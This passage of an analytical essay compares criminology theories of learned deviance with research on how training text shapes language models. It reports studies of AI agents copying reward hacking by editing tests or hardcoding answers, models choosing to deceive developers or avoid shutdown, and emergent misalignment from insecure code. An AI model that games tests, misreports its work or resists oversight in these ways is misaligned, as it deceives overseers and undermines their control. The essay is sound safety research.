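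None of these studies tests the proposal, and a test would be difficult. With about 30 mass killings a year, the count would often rise or fall by five or six by chance, so a policy that prevented three a year could easily go unnoticed. A policy that had no effect could also appear to work. Northeastern Global News' *Mass killings hit a 20-year low in US, Northeastern data shows* (2025) reports that mass killings in 2025 were 59% below the record of 41 in 2019. Fox, who discusses the figures in the article, considers 2019 an anomaly. A newspaper that stopped naming attackers in 2020 would have seen a large fall by 2025 whether or not its decision had any effect.

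### Counterparts in training text

Developers can control how many pages about an attack go into a language model's training text, how detailed they are and whether they praise the attacker. The amount of such text probably matters, as it did in the experiments with sabotage stories. The wish for fame has no obvious counterpart in language models. A model can learn to write a character who wants to be famous, but next-word training does not reward the model with attention. The main reason for removing attackers' names from newspapers would therefore not apply to training text. A forum post that celebrates an attack is a stronger candidate for deletion or rewriting than a sober court report that names the attacker.

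## Does rewriting harmful text or adding good examples change a model?

Journalists who follow guidelines for reporting on suicide leave out some details, reframe others, and add stories of people who coped. Developers of language models can do much the same with training text. They also have an advantage over journalists, because they can train several models on different versions of the same text and compare the results.

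### How Safety Pretraining treats a harmful page

Maini and colleagues first had a commercial language model, GPT-4o-mini, score a sample of web pages for risk. They used these scores to develop two cheaper classifiers that could process the whole collection. When the classifiers disagreed about a page, they used the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

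Pages scored 0 stayed as they were. For pages scored 1 to 3, another model wrote new versions in 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. It was instructed to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even when read in isolation. These new versions came to about 100 billion tokens.

Maini and colleagues turned pages scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which the assistant explains why it declines and offers an alternative where there is one. They then had a model rewrite the dialogues as ordinary-looking web articles about the ethics of the subject, which they called moral education.

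They also tried marking harmful pages with a warning token, a special symbol that was inserted at random points and made up 5% of the text. Because the token never appears in safe pages, a model trained this way gives it a higher probability when the text is becoming harmful. When the finished model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations, discards the half in which the warning token is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

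### What rewriting achieved by itself

After post-training that included examples of refusals, all of the 1.7-billion-parameter models refused nearly every harmful request, regardless of their pretraining text. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school math problems and tested them again, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

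| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | about 8% |

Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points compared with deleting every page that scored above 0, but by only 5.2 points compared with leaving every page unchanged. The 5.2-point drop also includes any effect of removing the worst pages, which the model trained on rewritten pages never received. The comparison didn't include a model trained on pages rewritten in the same formats without any explanation of the harm, so the improvement could come partly from cleaner prose.

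Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. The dialogues' success is less surprising, because they closely resemble the test, in which the right answer is a refusal. A rewritten page about a lynching looks nothing like the test, so its effect is more interesting, though modest.

The warning tokens worked much better when the researchers introduced them in pretraining. When they introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30% after the mathematics training. This supports their view that post-training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it. A developer who tested the models only before the mathematics training would have concluded that the pretraining text made no difference.

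### Safe pages first, then explanations

Perhaps developers should shelter models from harmful text early in training and explain it later, as parents might with small children and violence. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same materials and the same size of model. They added the rewritten pages and refusals to three models' training text, starting 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through each model's 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Before that point, the models read only safe pages. A fourth model read only safe pages throughout.

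With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model that read only safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. This fits the idea of sheltering a child first, but with SafeBeam it was best to start at the beginning, probably because the model had longer to associate the warning token with harmful text. Against strings of characters optimised to make the models comply, SafeBeam was more robust in the models that had started at 20% or 60%.

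No single starting point was therefore best. A later start also meant less safety material overall, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. Two studies have now found that safe pages alone do badly, but several of the same people worked on both, so an independent replication would be valuable.

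### Good and bad examples of AI systems

Good behaviour involves more than refusing harmful requests. Tice and colleagues tested whether models would choose to deceive their developers, avoid a shutdown or gain power. They wrote 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option, and gave them to models that differed only in their training text about AI.

For one model, the researchers removed pages about AI using a list of keywords, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. They made the list deliberately broad, so it also removed neutral pages, including a news report on a public discussion about the ethics of military AI. They trained other models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents, written as news articles, research papers, lectures and passages of science fiction, described an AI choosing either the good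 or the bad option and gave its reasons.

The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would extend to situations without matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-back questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
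|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Pages about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, adding good examples throughout had a much larger effect than removing pages about AI. Results on the matched questions overstate the effect a developer could expect, because the model had in effect read thousands of descriptions of the right answer to each question. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions is therefore more convincing. But a model also wrote those questions from texts on AI safety, so they cover similar dangers in a similar style.

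Adding bad examples throughout pretraining raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. Adding them at the end of pretraining had a far greater effect, even though it used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The text a model trains on last evidently affects it more, at least until post-training.

Fiction helped far less than the documents written for the test questions. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and steadfast AI, giving Huckleberry Finn such a companion, for example, and added more than 5,000 of these stories in a late stage of pretraining. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and being a good companion may have little to do with whether an AI should resist a shutdown. The short human stories that changed GPT-4.1's behaviour were more concentrated, and researchers used them in fine-tuning,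 where text tends to have more influence.

The benefit of good examples was also fairly narrow. Good examples in pretraining hardly changed the models' scores on a test of ordinary personality traits and did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Attaching a harmless reason to the bad examples worked better, largely preventing the problem in experiments on cheating.

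The researchers trained each model only once, because each run cost about $35,000. They varied the wording of the questions and the order of the options, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the same model again. The questions also measure how a model chooses between two written options, which may not match what it would do when it can act.

### Why did extra bad examples end below the baseline?

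The 27% is the oddest figure in the table. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining was slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, but 8 points better after both went through the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples early in training may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to remove.

They took this idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on a clean web collection plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The amount of clean text stayed constant while 4chan's share rose from 0% to 25%. The model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. Once the researchers tried to reduce the toxicity, the model trained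 with 4chan text became the less toxic of the two.

| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can push the activations the opposite way. The difficulty is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

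entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the direction for medicine, which could worsen its answers about illness. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units.

In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled with the others as the researchers added examples of it. They propose that toxicity works the same way, so that a model trained on little abusive text represents it mixed with other concepts, while one trained on more represents it distinctly enough to suppress without much other damage. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations more accurately when the training text included 4chan. This fits the explanation but doesn't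 measure entanglement directly.

Including toxic text in training had a practical benefit, at least for steering. Weak steering of the model trained with 10% forum text gave less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model (16.3 against 19.8), and did less harm to its general ability to predict text. Strong steering of the 10% model lowered toxicity to 2.6 but damaged prediction considerably more. The toxic text improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning by less than 2 points, and its benefit for steering shrank when it made up more than 10% of the training data. Toxicity here means offensive language, and a model that is easy to stop from swearing at people may not be as easy to stop from deceiving them.

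The explanation only partly fits Tice's 27%. Tice used two post-training methods, and one of them, training on pairs of answers, benefited from toxic text in Li's experiment. But the safety examples in Tice's post-training were mostly about harmful requests from users, not about AI systems that seek power, so it isn't clear why they would remove power-seeking. Bad examples at the end of pretraining also left the model 11 points worse than the unfiltered one. If bad examples help, the amount or the timing must matter a lot. Chance could also account for some of the difference, since each model had only one training run.

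### Does post-training outweigh the stories?

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that writing about misaligned AI could produce misaligned AI. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. The group has a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers, and some readers had complained that such scenarios might cause what they describe. Tice's question about an AI designing its own successor came from *AI 2027*.

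AI Futures Project thinks post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. Claude was trained on a great deal of science fiction but mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developer intended. It also seems to value animal welfare, as its developer does, which is not typical of the internet. When it does something its developers did not intend, such as flattering users, the cause is more often what they rewarded in post-training than what was in the pretraining text. The group expects post-training's influence to grow as developers spend more computing power on training models to solve hard problems, though it knows of no formal argument linking the share of computing power to the share of influence on values.

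It also points out that in Hu and colleagues' experiment, simple post-training removed most of the reward hacking that documents about Claude had caused. The researchers used those documents in fine-tuning, where they were much more prominent than a few stories would be in the middle of pretraining.

Tice's results support part of this argument. Before post-training, the models in the table ranged from 1% to 74% on the matched questions. Afterwards they ranged from 13% to 46%, so identical post-training removed more than half of the spread. By then, removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the rate only from 35% to 31%, which could be chance. One more scenario about a treacherous AI would presumably make no measurable difference.

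But even after the same post-training, the model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned option 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The gap also remained after another round of fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions. A difference of 22 points suggests that pretraining is more than a minor influence.

Better post-training might have closed that gap. OLMo 3, an openly available model of similar size, scored 15% without the good examples Tice and colleagues used. They largely copied its post-training but left out reinforcement learning, and its pretraining was also different, so this comparison can't show which stage made the difference. Llama 2, an older model, scored 44% after post-training. Nobody in this dispute has yet compared good examples in pretraining with post-training aimed at the same dangers.

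So far, AI Futures Project's position is well supported for individual stories but less well supported for pretraining as a whole. It also says that if self-fulfilling misalignment were real, developers could just give a model a million stories about AIs that behave well. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million documents of that kind, and they worked, although the team's experiments with novels did not.

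### Deleting, reframing and adding

The evidence for adding good examples is the strongest of the three, because the effect was large, extended to held-out questions and persisted after post-training. The approach resembles the Papageno effect, in which stories of people who coped with a crisis seem to protect readers. In Tice's documents, the AI often considers the harmful option and then rejects it. The evidence for reframing is weaker, because it comes from one line of research that found a modest improvement and didn't control for the style of the rewriting.

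Deleting training text has given contradictory results. Removing pages about AI led models to make better choices on behalf of an AI, while removing every page with any risk led them to comply with more harmful requests. The two tests require different things. A model has to recognise fraud to refuse a request for help with it, and may do this badly if it has never read about fraud. Not having read that AIs behave badly may be enough for a model to choose well on behalf of an AI.

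Suicide-reporting guidelines also call for less deletion than these experiments used. A journalist who omits the method still reports the death, whereas a filter removes the whole page. The closest equivalent would be to cut only the usable instructions from a page, but none of these studies tested that on its own. The filter that Mendu and colleagues developed at Microsoft is closer to what editors do, because it aims to remove pages that promote harm and keep those that only discuss it. However, they did not train models on the filtered text to test whether it made the models safer.

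Developers' own summaries can be much less specific. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text as "diverse, curated, high-quality". It reports that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These percentages reflect every stage of training, so they don't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. Maini and colleagues propose that anyone releasing a dataset publish a safety report card with it, giving the share of pages at each risk score and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. Outsiders could then at least compare the text different models were trained on.

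## Is knowing how to commit a crime learned separately from wanting to?

A web page about fraud can teach a reader how to commit it, make it seem acceptable, or both. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland distinguished the techniques of crime from the motives for it in his theory of differential association, set out in the 1947 edition of his textbook *Principles of Criminology*. He thought people learn both from other people.

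### Sutherland's balance of definitions

Sutherland set out the theory in nine propositions. He argued that nobody is born a criminal and that people learn crime by communicating with others, mainly in close groups such as family and friends. They learn techniques, which can be simple or complicated. McGloin and Thomas (2019), in *Peer Influence and Delinquency*, give the examples of throwing a punch properly and hotwiring a car. People also learn motives, attitudes and rationalizations. *Learning Theories*, a chapter in a criminology textbook, describes this as instruction in both how to commit crimes and why.

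Sutherland had a narrow idea of motive. A thief wants money, but so does someone who works overtime, so wanting money can't explain theft. In the lecture notes *Differential Association*, Lanfear (2021) compares such general wants to breathing, which every act requires and so doesn't distinguish crimes from other acts. For Sutherland, a theory of crime has to explain why someone is willing to break the law to get the money.

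Sutherland thought that wanting to commit a crime depended on "definitions", meaning attitudes that make breaking a law seem acceptable or unacceptable. "Insurers expect people to exaggerate" is a definition favourable to fraud, and "other customers pay for your exaggeration" is an unfavourable one. Most people hear both kinds. Sutherland's central proposition was that a person becomes delinquent because definitions favourable to breaking the law outweigh unfavourable ones. Techniques aren't part of this balance, so someone can know how to exaggerate an insurance claim and never do it.

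Some people's definitions count for more than others'. Sutherland listed four reasons: how often two people meet (frequency), how long they have known each other (duration), how early in life they met (priority) and how attached they are (intensity). One way to write this is

excess = sum of w × (f − u)

where f and u are the numbers of favourable and unfavourable definitions a person hears from someone, and w is that someone's weight. Suppose a boy hears four favourable definitions and one unfavourable one from an older brother with a weight of 3, and four unfavourable ones from each of two teachers with a weight of 1. The excess is 3 × (4 − 1) − 4 − 4 = 1. The boy has heard nine unfavourable definitions and only four favourable ones, but the balance still favours crime.

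These weights are invented, and Sutherland's theory doesn't provide real ones. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a criminologist can always explain an honest boy with delinquent friends by supposing that his parents had more weight.

Ronald Akers, an American criminologist, restated Sutherland's theory as social learning theory. He kept its ideas about associates and definitions, and added imitation and differential reinforcement, the rewards and punishments that people receive or expect for a crime. These additions bring the theory closer to Bandura's. On Akers's account, friends can encourage theft by admiring it, even if they never argue that it is acceptable.

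### Friends' behaviour and friends' opinions

Criminologists agree that delinquents tend to have delinquent friends. In 2010 Travis Pratt and colleagues pooled the research on Akers's theory and found that offending was strongly linked to delinquent associates and to attitudes that favour offending, which Akers calls "definitions", and more weakly to reinforcement and imitation. McGloin and Thomas report that the link with delinquent friends was at least comparable to those with other well-known predictors, such as low self-control. A later meta-analysis of 83 studies, *Revisiting the Empirical Status of Social Learning Theory on Substance Use*, found medium-sized effects for substance use.

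If people learn crime mainly through definitions, meaning attitudes for or against it, friends' attitudes should affect delinquency more than friends' behaviour does. Warr and Stafford (1991), in *Influence of Delinquent Peers*, tested this with a national survey of young Americans and found that friends' attitudes had only a small effect compared with their behaviour. The effect of friends' behaviour remained strong after controlling for the friends' attitudes and the teenager's own. When friends disapproved of an act but did it anyway, their behaviour seemed to outweigh their disapproval.

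Warr and Stafford concluded that delinquency comes mostly from something other than attitudes acquired from friends, such as imitation, seeing friends rewarded, or pressure to conform. The survey couldn't distinguish between these influences. As McGloin and Thomas point out, its measure of friends' behaviour captured every kind of influence except attitudes. Sutherland could also reply that behaviour communicates a definition. A friend who calls shoplifting wrong but does it anyway shows that the rule isn't very important to him. Other research, including a 1982 study by Ross Matsueda, supports a role for attitudes. Matsueda found that attitudes accounted for part of the link between having delinquent friends and offending.

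Friends may also make crime more likely without teaching anything. In 1996 Wayne Osgood and colleagues argued that teenagers who spend time together without adults or a planned activity get into trouble even if none of them was already delinquent. They have an opportunity and an appreciative audience, and one of them can keep watch.

### Do delinquents choose delinquent friends?

All of these findings could arise because people choose friends who resemble them. The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that children with poor self-control both break rules and end up as one another's friends. If so, the friends don't cause the rule-breaking. Gottfredson and Hirschi also objected that surveys usually ask teenagers what their friends do, and a boy who steals may assume that his friends steal too. According to McGloin and Thomas, the link weakens but doesn't disappear when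 researchers question the friends directly.

To separate influence from selection, researchers can survey a whole network, such as a school, several times. A statistical model then estimates whether people's offending becomes more like their friends', and whether they befriend people whose offending already resembles theirs. *Selection and Influence* (Gallupe, McLevey and Brown, 2019) combined studies of this kind and found evidence for both, with 21 estimates of influence and 28 of selection, each covering about 21,000 people. The influence estimates describe changes in behaviour and the selection estimates describe the start of friendships, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which process is stronger.

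Random assignment would rule out selection. Researchers can hardly assign teenagers to criminal friends, but they can assign participants to a stranger who cheats. In 2013, Raymond Paternoster and colleagues paid people for their performance on a memory task. In one group, an accomplice of the researchers announced that he was going to cheat and then did so. Of the participants who saw this, 38% cheated, compared with none of those whose accomplice worked silently. This is good evidence that an example can cause cheating, though a few minutes beside a cheating stranger is very different from years of friendship with a criminal.

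### An admission in the team chat

Researchers can also randomly assign companions to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested Sutherland's theory this way in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a preregistered study of 420 teams across seven models. Each team had three agents that ran on the same model and shared a chat with a fourth, Agent 4, whose messages the researchers wrote.

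Each agent had a small programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. In one task, the code had to identify leap years by the usual rule, but the fifth test wrongly counted 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either editing the tests or writing in the wrong answer for that one case. To add pressure, the instructions told the agents that their previous three attempts had failed.

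After all three agents had run their tests, Agent 4 in some teams admitted to writing in the expected answer and added that "everyone does it". In other teams, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained the problem in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, as measured by software.

| Model | Silent Agent 4 | Honest Agent 4 | Cheating Agent 4 |
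|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| All models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

Most of the difference in the averages comes from one model, DeepSeek. Of the 420 agents in each condition, 14 more cheated after Agent 4's admission than after its silence, and 12 of those were DeepSeek agents. Among the other six models, 219 of 360 agents cheated after the admission and 217 after silence. The honest message reduced the number of agents that cheated by 30, and DeepSeek accounts for 20 of that reduction. In a smaller set of 60 teams that mixed models from different developers, the honest message didn't reduce cheating (65.0%, compared with 60.0% after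 silence).

Ozer and colleagues suggest that Agent 4 could influence only models that had not yet decided what to do. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol, since 86.1% of its agents had already written in the wrong answer by their first test run, and none of them opened the chat to read the message. It partly fits Kimi, where the figure was 67.8%. But it doesn't explain why almost all of Gemini's agents later cheated whatever Agent 4 had done, since only 3.3% had cheated by their first test run and nearly all of them read the message.

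The two Claude models are the clearest example of knowing how to cheat without wanting to. More than 90% of their agents read the messages, so most of those teamed with a cheating Agent 4 had just learned how it made its tests pass. None of them did the same, and most told the user in their final report that Agent 4 had cheated.

DeepSeek is more like the people Sutherland wrote about. It hardly needed to learn the technique, because 78.3% of its agents cheated even when Agent 4 posted nothing. The admission more plausibly made cheating seem acceptable, and the agents' explanations support this. Across all models, 13.7% of the agents that cheated after the admission described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated after silence. For DeepSeek, the figures were 35.6% and 2.1%. Many of these agents called cheating the team's norm, although they had heard of only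 one teammate doing it.

The excuse may not have caused the agents to cheat. They might have cheated because Agent 4 had, and then used its excuse in their reports. Agent 4's message contained an example, a technique and a justification, so the experiment can't show which of them had the effect. The count of excuses is also uncertain, because the two AI judges that read the explanations often disagreed about which ones claimed that cheating was normal. If we count only the claims that both judges identified, the percentages fall to 7.9% and 2.3%.

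The experiment also leaves out much of Sutherland's theory, because a single message from an unfamiliar teammate can't test the effects of frequency, duration, priority or intensity. The study is a preprint about one kind of rule, and its agents read the message in their context instead of being trained on it. It is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn from training on thousands of similar admissions.

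### Copying code instead of an admission

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied whether agents also pick up cheating from each other's work. To produce agents that cheated, they trained small models on documents about how coding tests run, including facts that someone could use to tamper with the tests, and then rewarded the models for passing tests that were open to tampering. They showed these agents' code to other agents that had not had this training and were working on different tasks.

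Agents trained with only the documents or only the rewards passed on almost no cheating, presumably because they rarely wrote code that cheated. The agents therefore seem to have needed both a technique and a reason to use it. The reason was a reward for their own actions, which is closer to Akers's reinforcement than to what Sutherland meant by a definition.

The agents that read the code also had to be able and willing to copy the cheating. After reading five examples from one of the cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. Most of the open models also stayed close to zero. A low rate could mean that a model refused to cheat or that it couldn't work out how.

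GPT-5.5, at least, was able to cheat despite its low rate. In another experiment, agents that failed on their first attempt could see the test results and try again. With ten examples, GPT-5.5 then cheated on 24.9% of the tasks it had failed at first. As in Bandura's 1965 experiment, the first test alone would have been misleading.

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 are consistent with the Claude models' perfect record in the team chats. The chats used later versions, and Agent 4 openly admitted to cheating. In the Meta experiment, the code that tampered with the tests could look like ordinary test setup. An agent might copy it without recognising it as cheating, and so learn the technique without any change in motive.

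Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, each of which learned from the one before. In some chains the cheating continued after the original cheat had gone. They worked out when this should happen:

R = k × a ÷ s

Suppose an agent reads k examples. Let a be its chance of cheating when exactly one of them contains cheating, and s its chance of passing the tests when none does. If a small fraction x of the examples contain cheating, the agent has a chance of about kx of seeing one and kxa of copying it. Only code that passes the tests goes to the next agent, so the fraction of that code that contains cheating is about kxa ÷ s. This is x multiplied by R, where R = ka ÷ s, so cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

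For instance, if k = 5 and a = 0.1, R is 0.63 on easy tasks that agents pass 80% of the time and 1.67 on hard tasks they pass 30% of the time. Agents produce many honest solutions on easy tasks, and these crowd out the cheating ones. This is a little like Sutherland's balance, in which the number of bad influences matters less than how they compare with the good ones.

In one set of chains, the code also gained more comments justifying the cheating, and the comments became more persuasive. When given five examples of code from the sixth agent in such a chain, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, cheated on 82.8% of the tasks it had failed at first, compared with 15.8% when the examples came from the original cheat. Both sets of examples used the same basic trick, so the justifications may well have made the difference. But a much more capable model had written the later code, which may have been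 more convincing in other ways.

This study is also a preprint. It covers only Python programming and three known ways of tampering with tests. Its examples were in the agents' context, as Agent 4's message was.

### Techniques and motives on a page

Sutherland's distinction can apply to individual sentences in training text. Suppose an office keeps a tin of biscuits and allows each person one a day. A page about the tin might include the following sentences.

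| Sentence | Technique | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| The lid stays quiet if you press the middle as you turn it. | Yes | None |
| Everyone here takes three, and nobody minds. | No | Favourable |
| Everyone takes three, and the lid stays quiet if you press the middle. | Yes | Favourable |
| The tin is blue and holds forty biscuits. | No | None |
| Priya got none today because someone had taken three. | No | Unfavourable |

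A filter for instructions would remove the two sentences about the quiet lid and leave "everyone here takes three, and nobody minds". That could be a mistake, since a model has probably learned how lids work from thousands of other pages, and the attitude is the only new thing it could learn here. Removing the instructions matters much more when the technique is rare and dangerous, such as a way of making a weapon, because a model that has learned them could help a malicious user even with no inclination to cause harm itself.

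A page can also combine a technique with an unfavourable definition, much as Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages do. For example, a court report may explain how a fraud worked and how it harmed the victims. Suicide-reporting guidelines treat technique and definition separately, with one recommendation against describing the method and another against language that glamorises or normalises suicide.

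Sutherland's four weights have only rough counterparts in training. Frequency has the closest, since GPT-4.1 copied sabotage more reliably after 2,000 stories about it than after 100. Intensity has a looser one, in that characters from prestigious universities had more influence. Priority may work the other way round. Sutherland thought early associations mattered most, but in Tice and colleagues' experiments, examples at the end of pretraining changed models' choices more than examples spread throughout it. This isn't a direct test, because none of their models was trained on the examples only at the beginning.

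Researchers could test techniques and motives separately by splitting Agent 4's message. In some teams, Agent 4 would explain only how it made the test pass. In others, it would claim only that everyone cheats, and in the rest it would do both or neither. Researchers could split training documents the same way, then test what each model knows about cheating and whether it chooses to cheat when the question includes instructions. If Sutherland's distinction holds for language models, the claim that everyone cheats should change their choices even when they learn no new technique, and the instructions should add to their knowledge without making them more willing to cheat.

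## Do learned excuses make harm more likely?

Someone can believe that stealing is wrong and still steal, if they have a reason why the rule doesn't apply this time. In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called such reasons techniques of neutralization. They argued that delinquents learn these techniques from other people, much as Sutherland thought people learn definitions favourable to crime, and that having one ready makes an offence possible. They disagreed with colleagues who thought delinquents simply rejected ordinary morality, arguing that delinquents often feel guilty, admire honest people and regard some victims as off limits.

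Bandura reached a similar view from psychology. In his theory, people's own disapproval is one of the incentives that stop them from performing what they have learned. He called switching off this disapproval moral disengagement, and listed eight ways people do it. The table matches the two lists, with examples of what a teenager might say about stealing a classmate's bicycle.

| Excuse | Sykes and Matza | Bandura |
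|---|---|---|
| "The older boys told me to." | Denial of responsibility | Displacement of responsibility |
| "There were five of us, so it wasn't really me." | Denial of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility |
| "His parents will buy him another." | Denial of injury | Distortion of consequences |
| "I only borrowed it." | Denial of injury | Euphemistic labelling |
| "He shouldn't have insulted me." | Denial of the victim | Attribution of blame |
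| "He's an animal anyway." | Denial of the victim, loosely | Dehumanization |
| "My brother needed it to get to work." | Appeal to higher loyalties | Moral justification |
| "The teachers are bigger crooks than I am." | Condemnation of the condemners | No close match |
| "Other people steal cars." | No close match | Advantageous comparison |

Some of these pairings are approximate. Sykes and Matza used "higher loyalties" mostly to mean loyalty to friends or a gang, whereas Bandura's "moral justification" covers any cause that seems worthy, including a war.

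### Before the act or after it?

In 2014 Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel pooled 27 samples with 17,776 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18, and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This correlation corresponds to about 8% of the variation in aggression and is several times larger than recent estimates for violent games. It was higher among adolescents than among younger children, and higher in studies that measured excuses and aggression in the same way, for instance by asking the same child about both. Part of the correlation therefore probably comes from using the same method to measure both.

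The correlation doesn't show whether the excuse or the harm came first. A boy who has hit someone has a motive to say afterwards that the other boy deserved it, even if he didn't think so at the time.

Some evidence suggests that excuses can precede harm. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, participants gave stronger electric shocks to people after overhearing an assistant describe them as animals. Because the researchers decided who heard this description, the experiment shows that an excuse from someone else can increase aggression, but not that people prepare their own. In 1994 the criminologist Robert Agnew analysed a survey that questioned the same young Americans more than once, and found that those who accepted excuses for violence tended to be more violent later. However, the same pattern could appear if some of the teenagers had already spent years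 fighting and excusing it.

Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of this research in 2005 and argued that criminologists had been asking the wrong question, because it makes little sense to excuse something one has not yet done. They thought excuses were more likely to explain why people continue to offend or stop. For example, someone who hits a classmate may decide afterward that the classmate deserved it, feel less guilty and find the next fight easier. Maruna and Copes also doubted that all excuses are harmful, or that offenders can reform only by accepting complete responsibility.

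### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In language models, researchers can control the order by putting a reason in the training text and then measuring what the model does. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. On subjects unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

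The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the researchers chose the eight after seeing the results, because those questions produced interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore a better guide to how often the model gave misaligned answers.

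Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code as the main dataset, but the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as showing students on a security course what flawed code looks like. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

This seems to be the reverse of what happens in people, but the experiments measured different things. Berkowitz's insulted participants were more aggressive after watching a beating that seemed deserved, and neutralization theory also predicts that a reason makes harm more likely. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the classroom version still write insecure code about as often as models trained without the reason. The reason only limited how far bad behaviour spread to other topics.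 Berkowitz measured whether people hurt someone, not whether they also became more willing to lie or steal.

A request for flawed code to use in a class also differs from a neutralization because it makes writing the code helpful, whereas a neutralization excuses an act that is still wrong. The closest equivalent to a neutralization would be an assistant that hides a flaw in a customer's program and remarks that the company can afford a break-in. Betley's three code datasets included no such examples, so they can't show whether this kind of excuse would limit the spread of bad behaviour or increase it.

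### What the reason implies about the speaker

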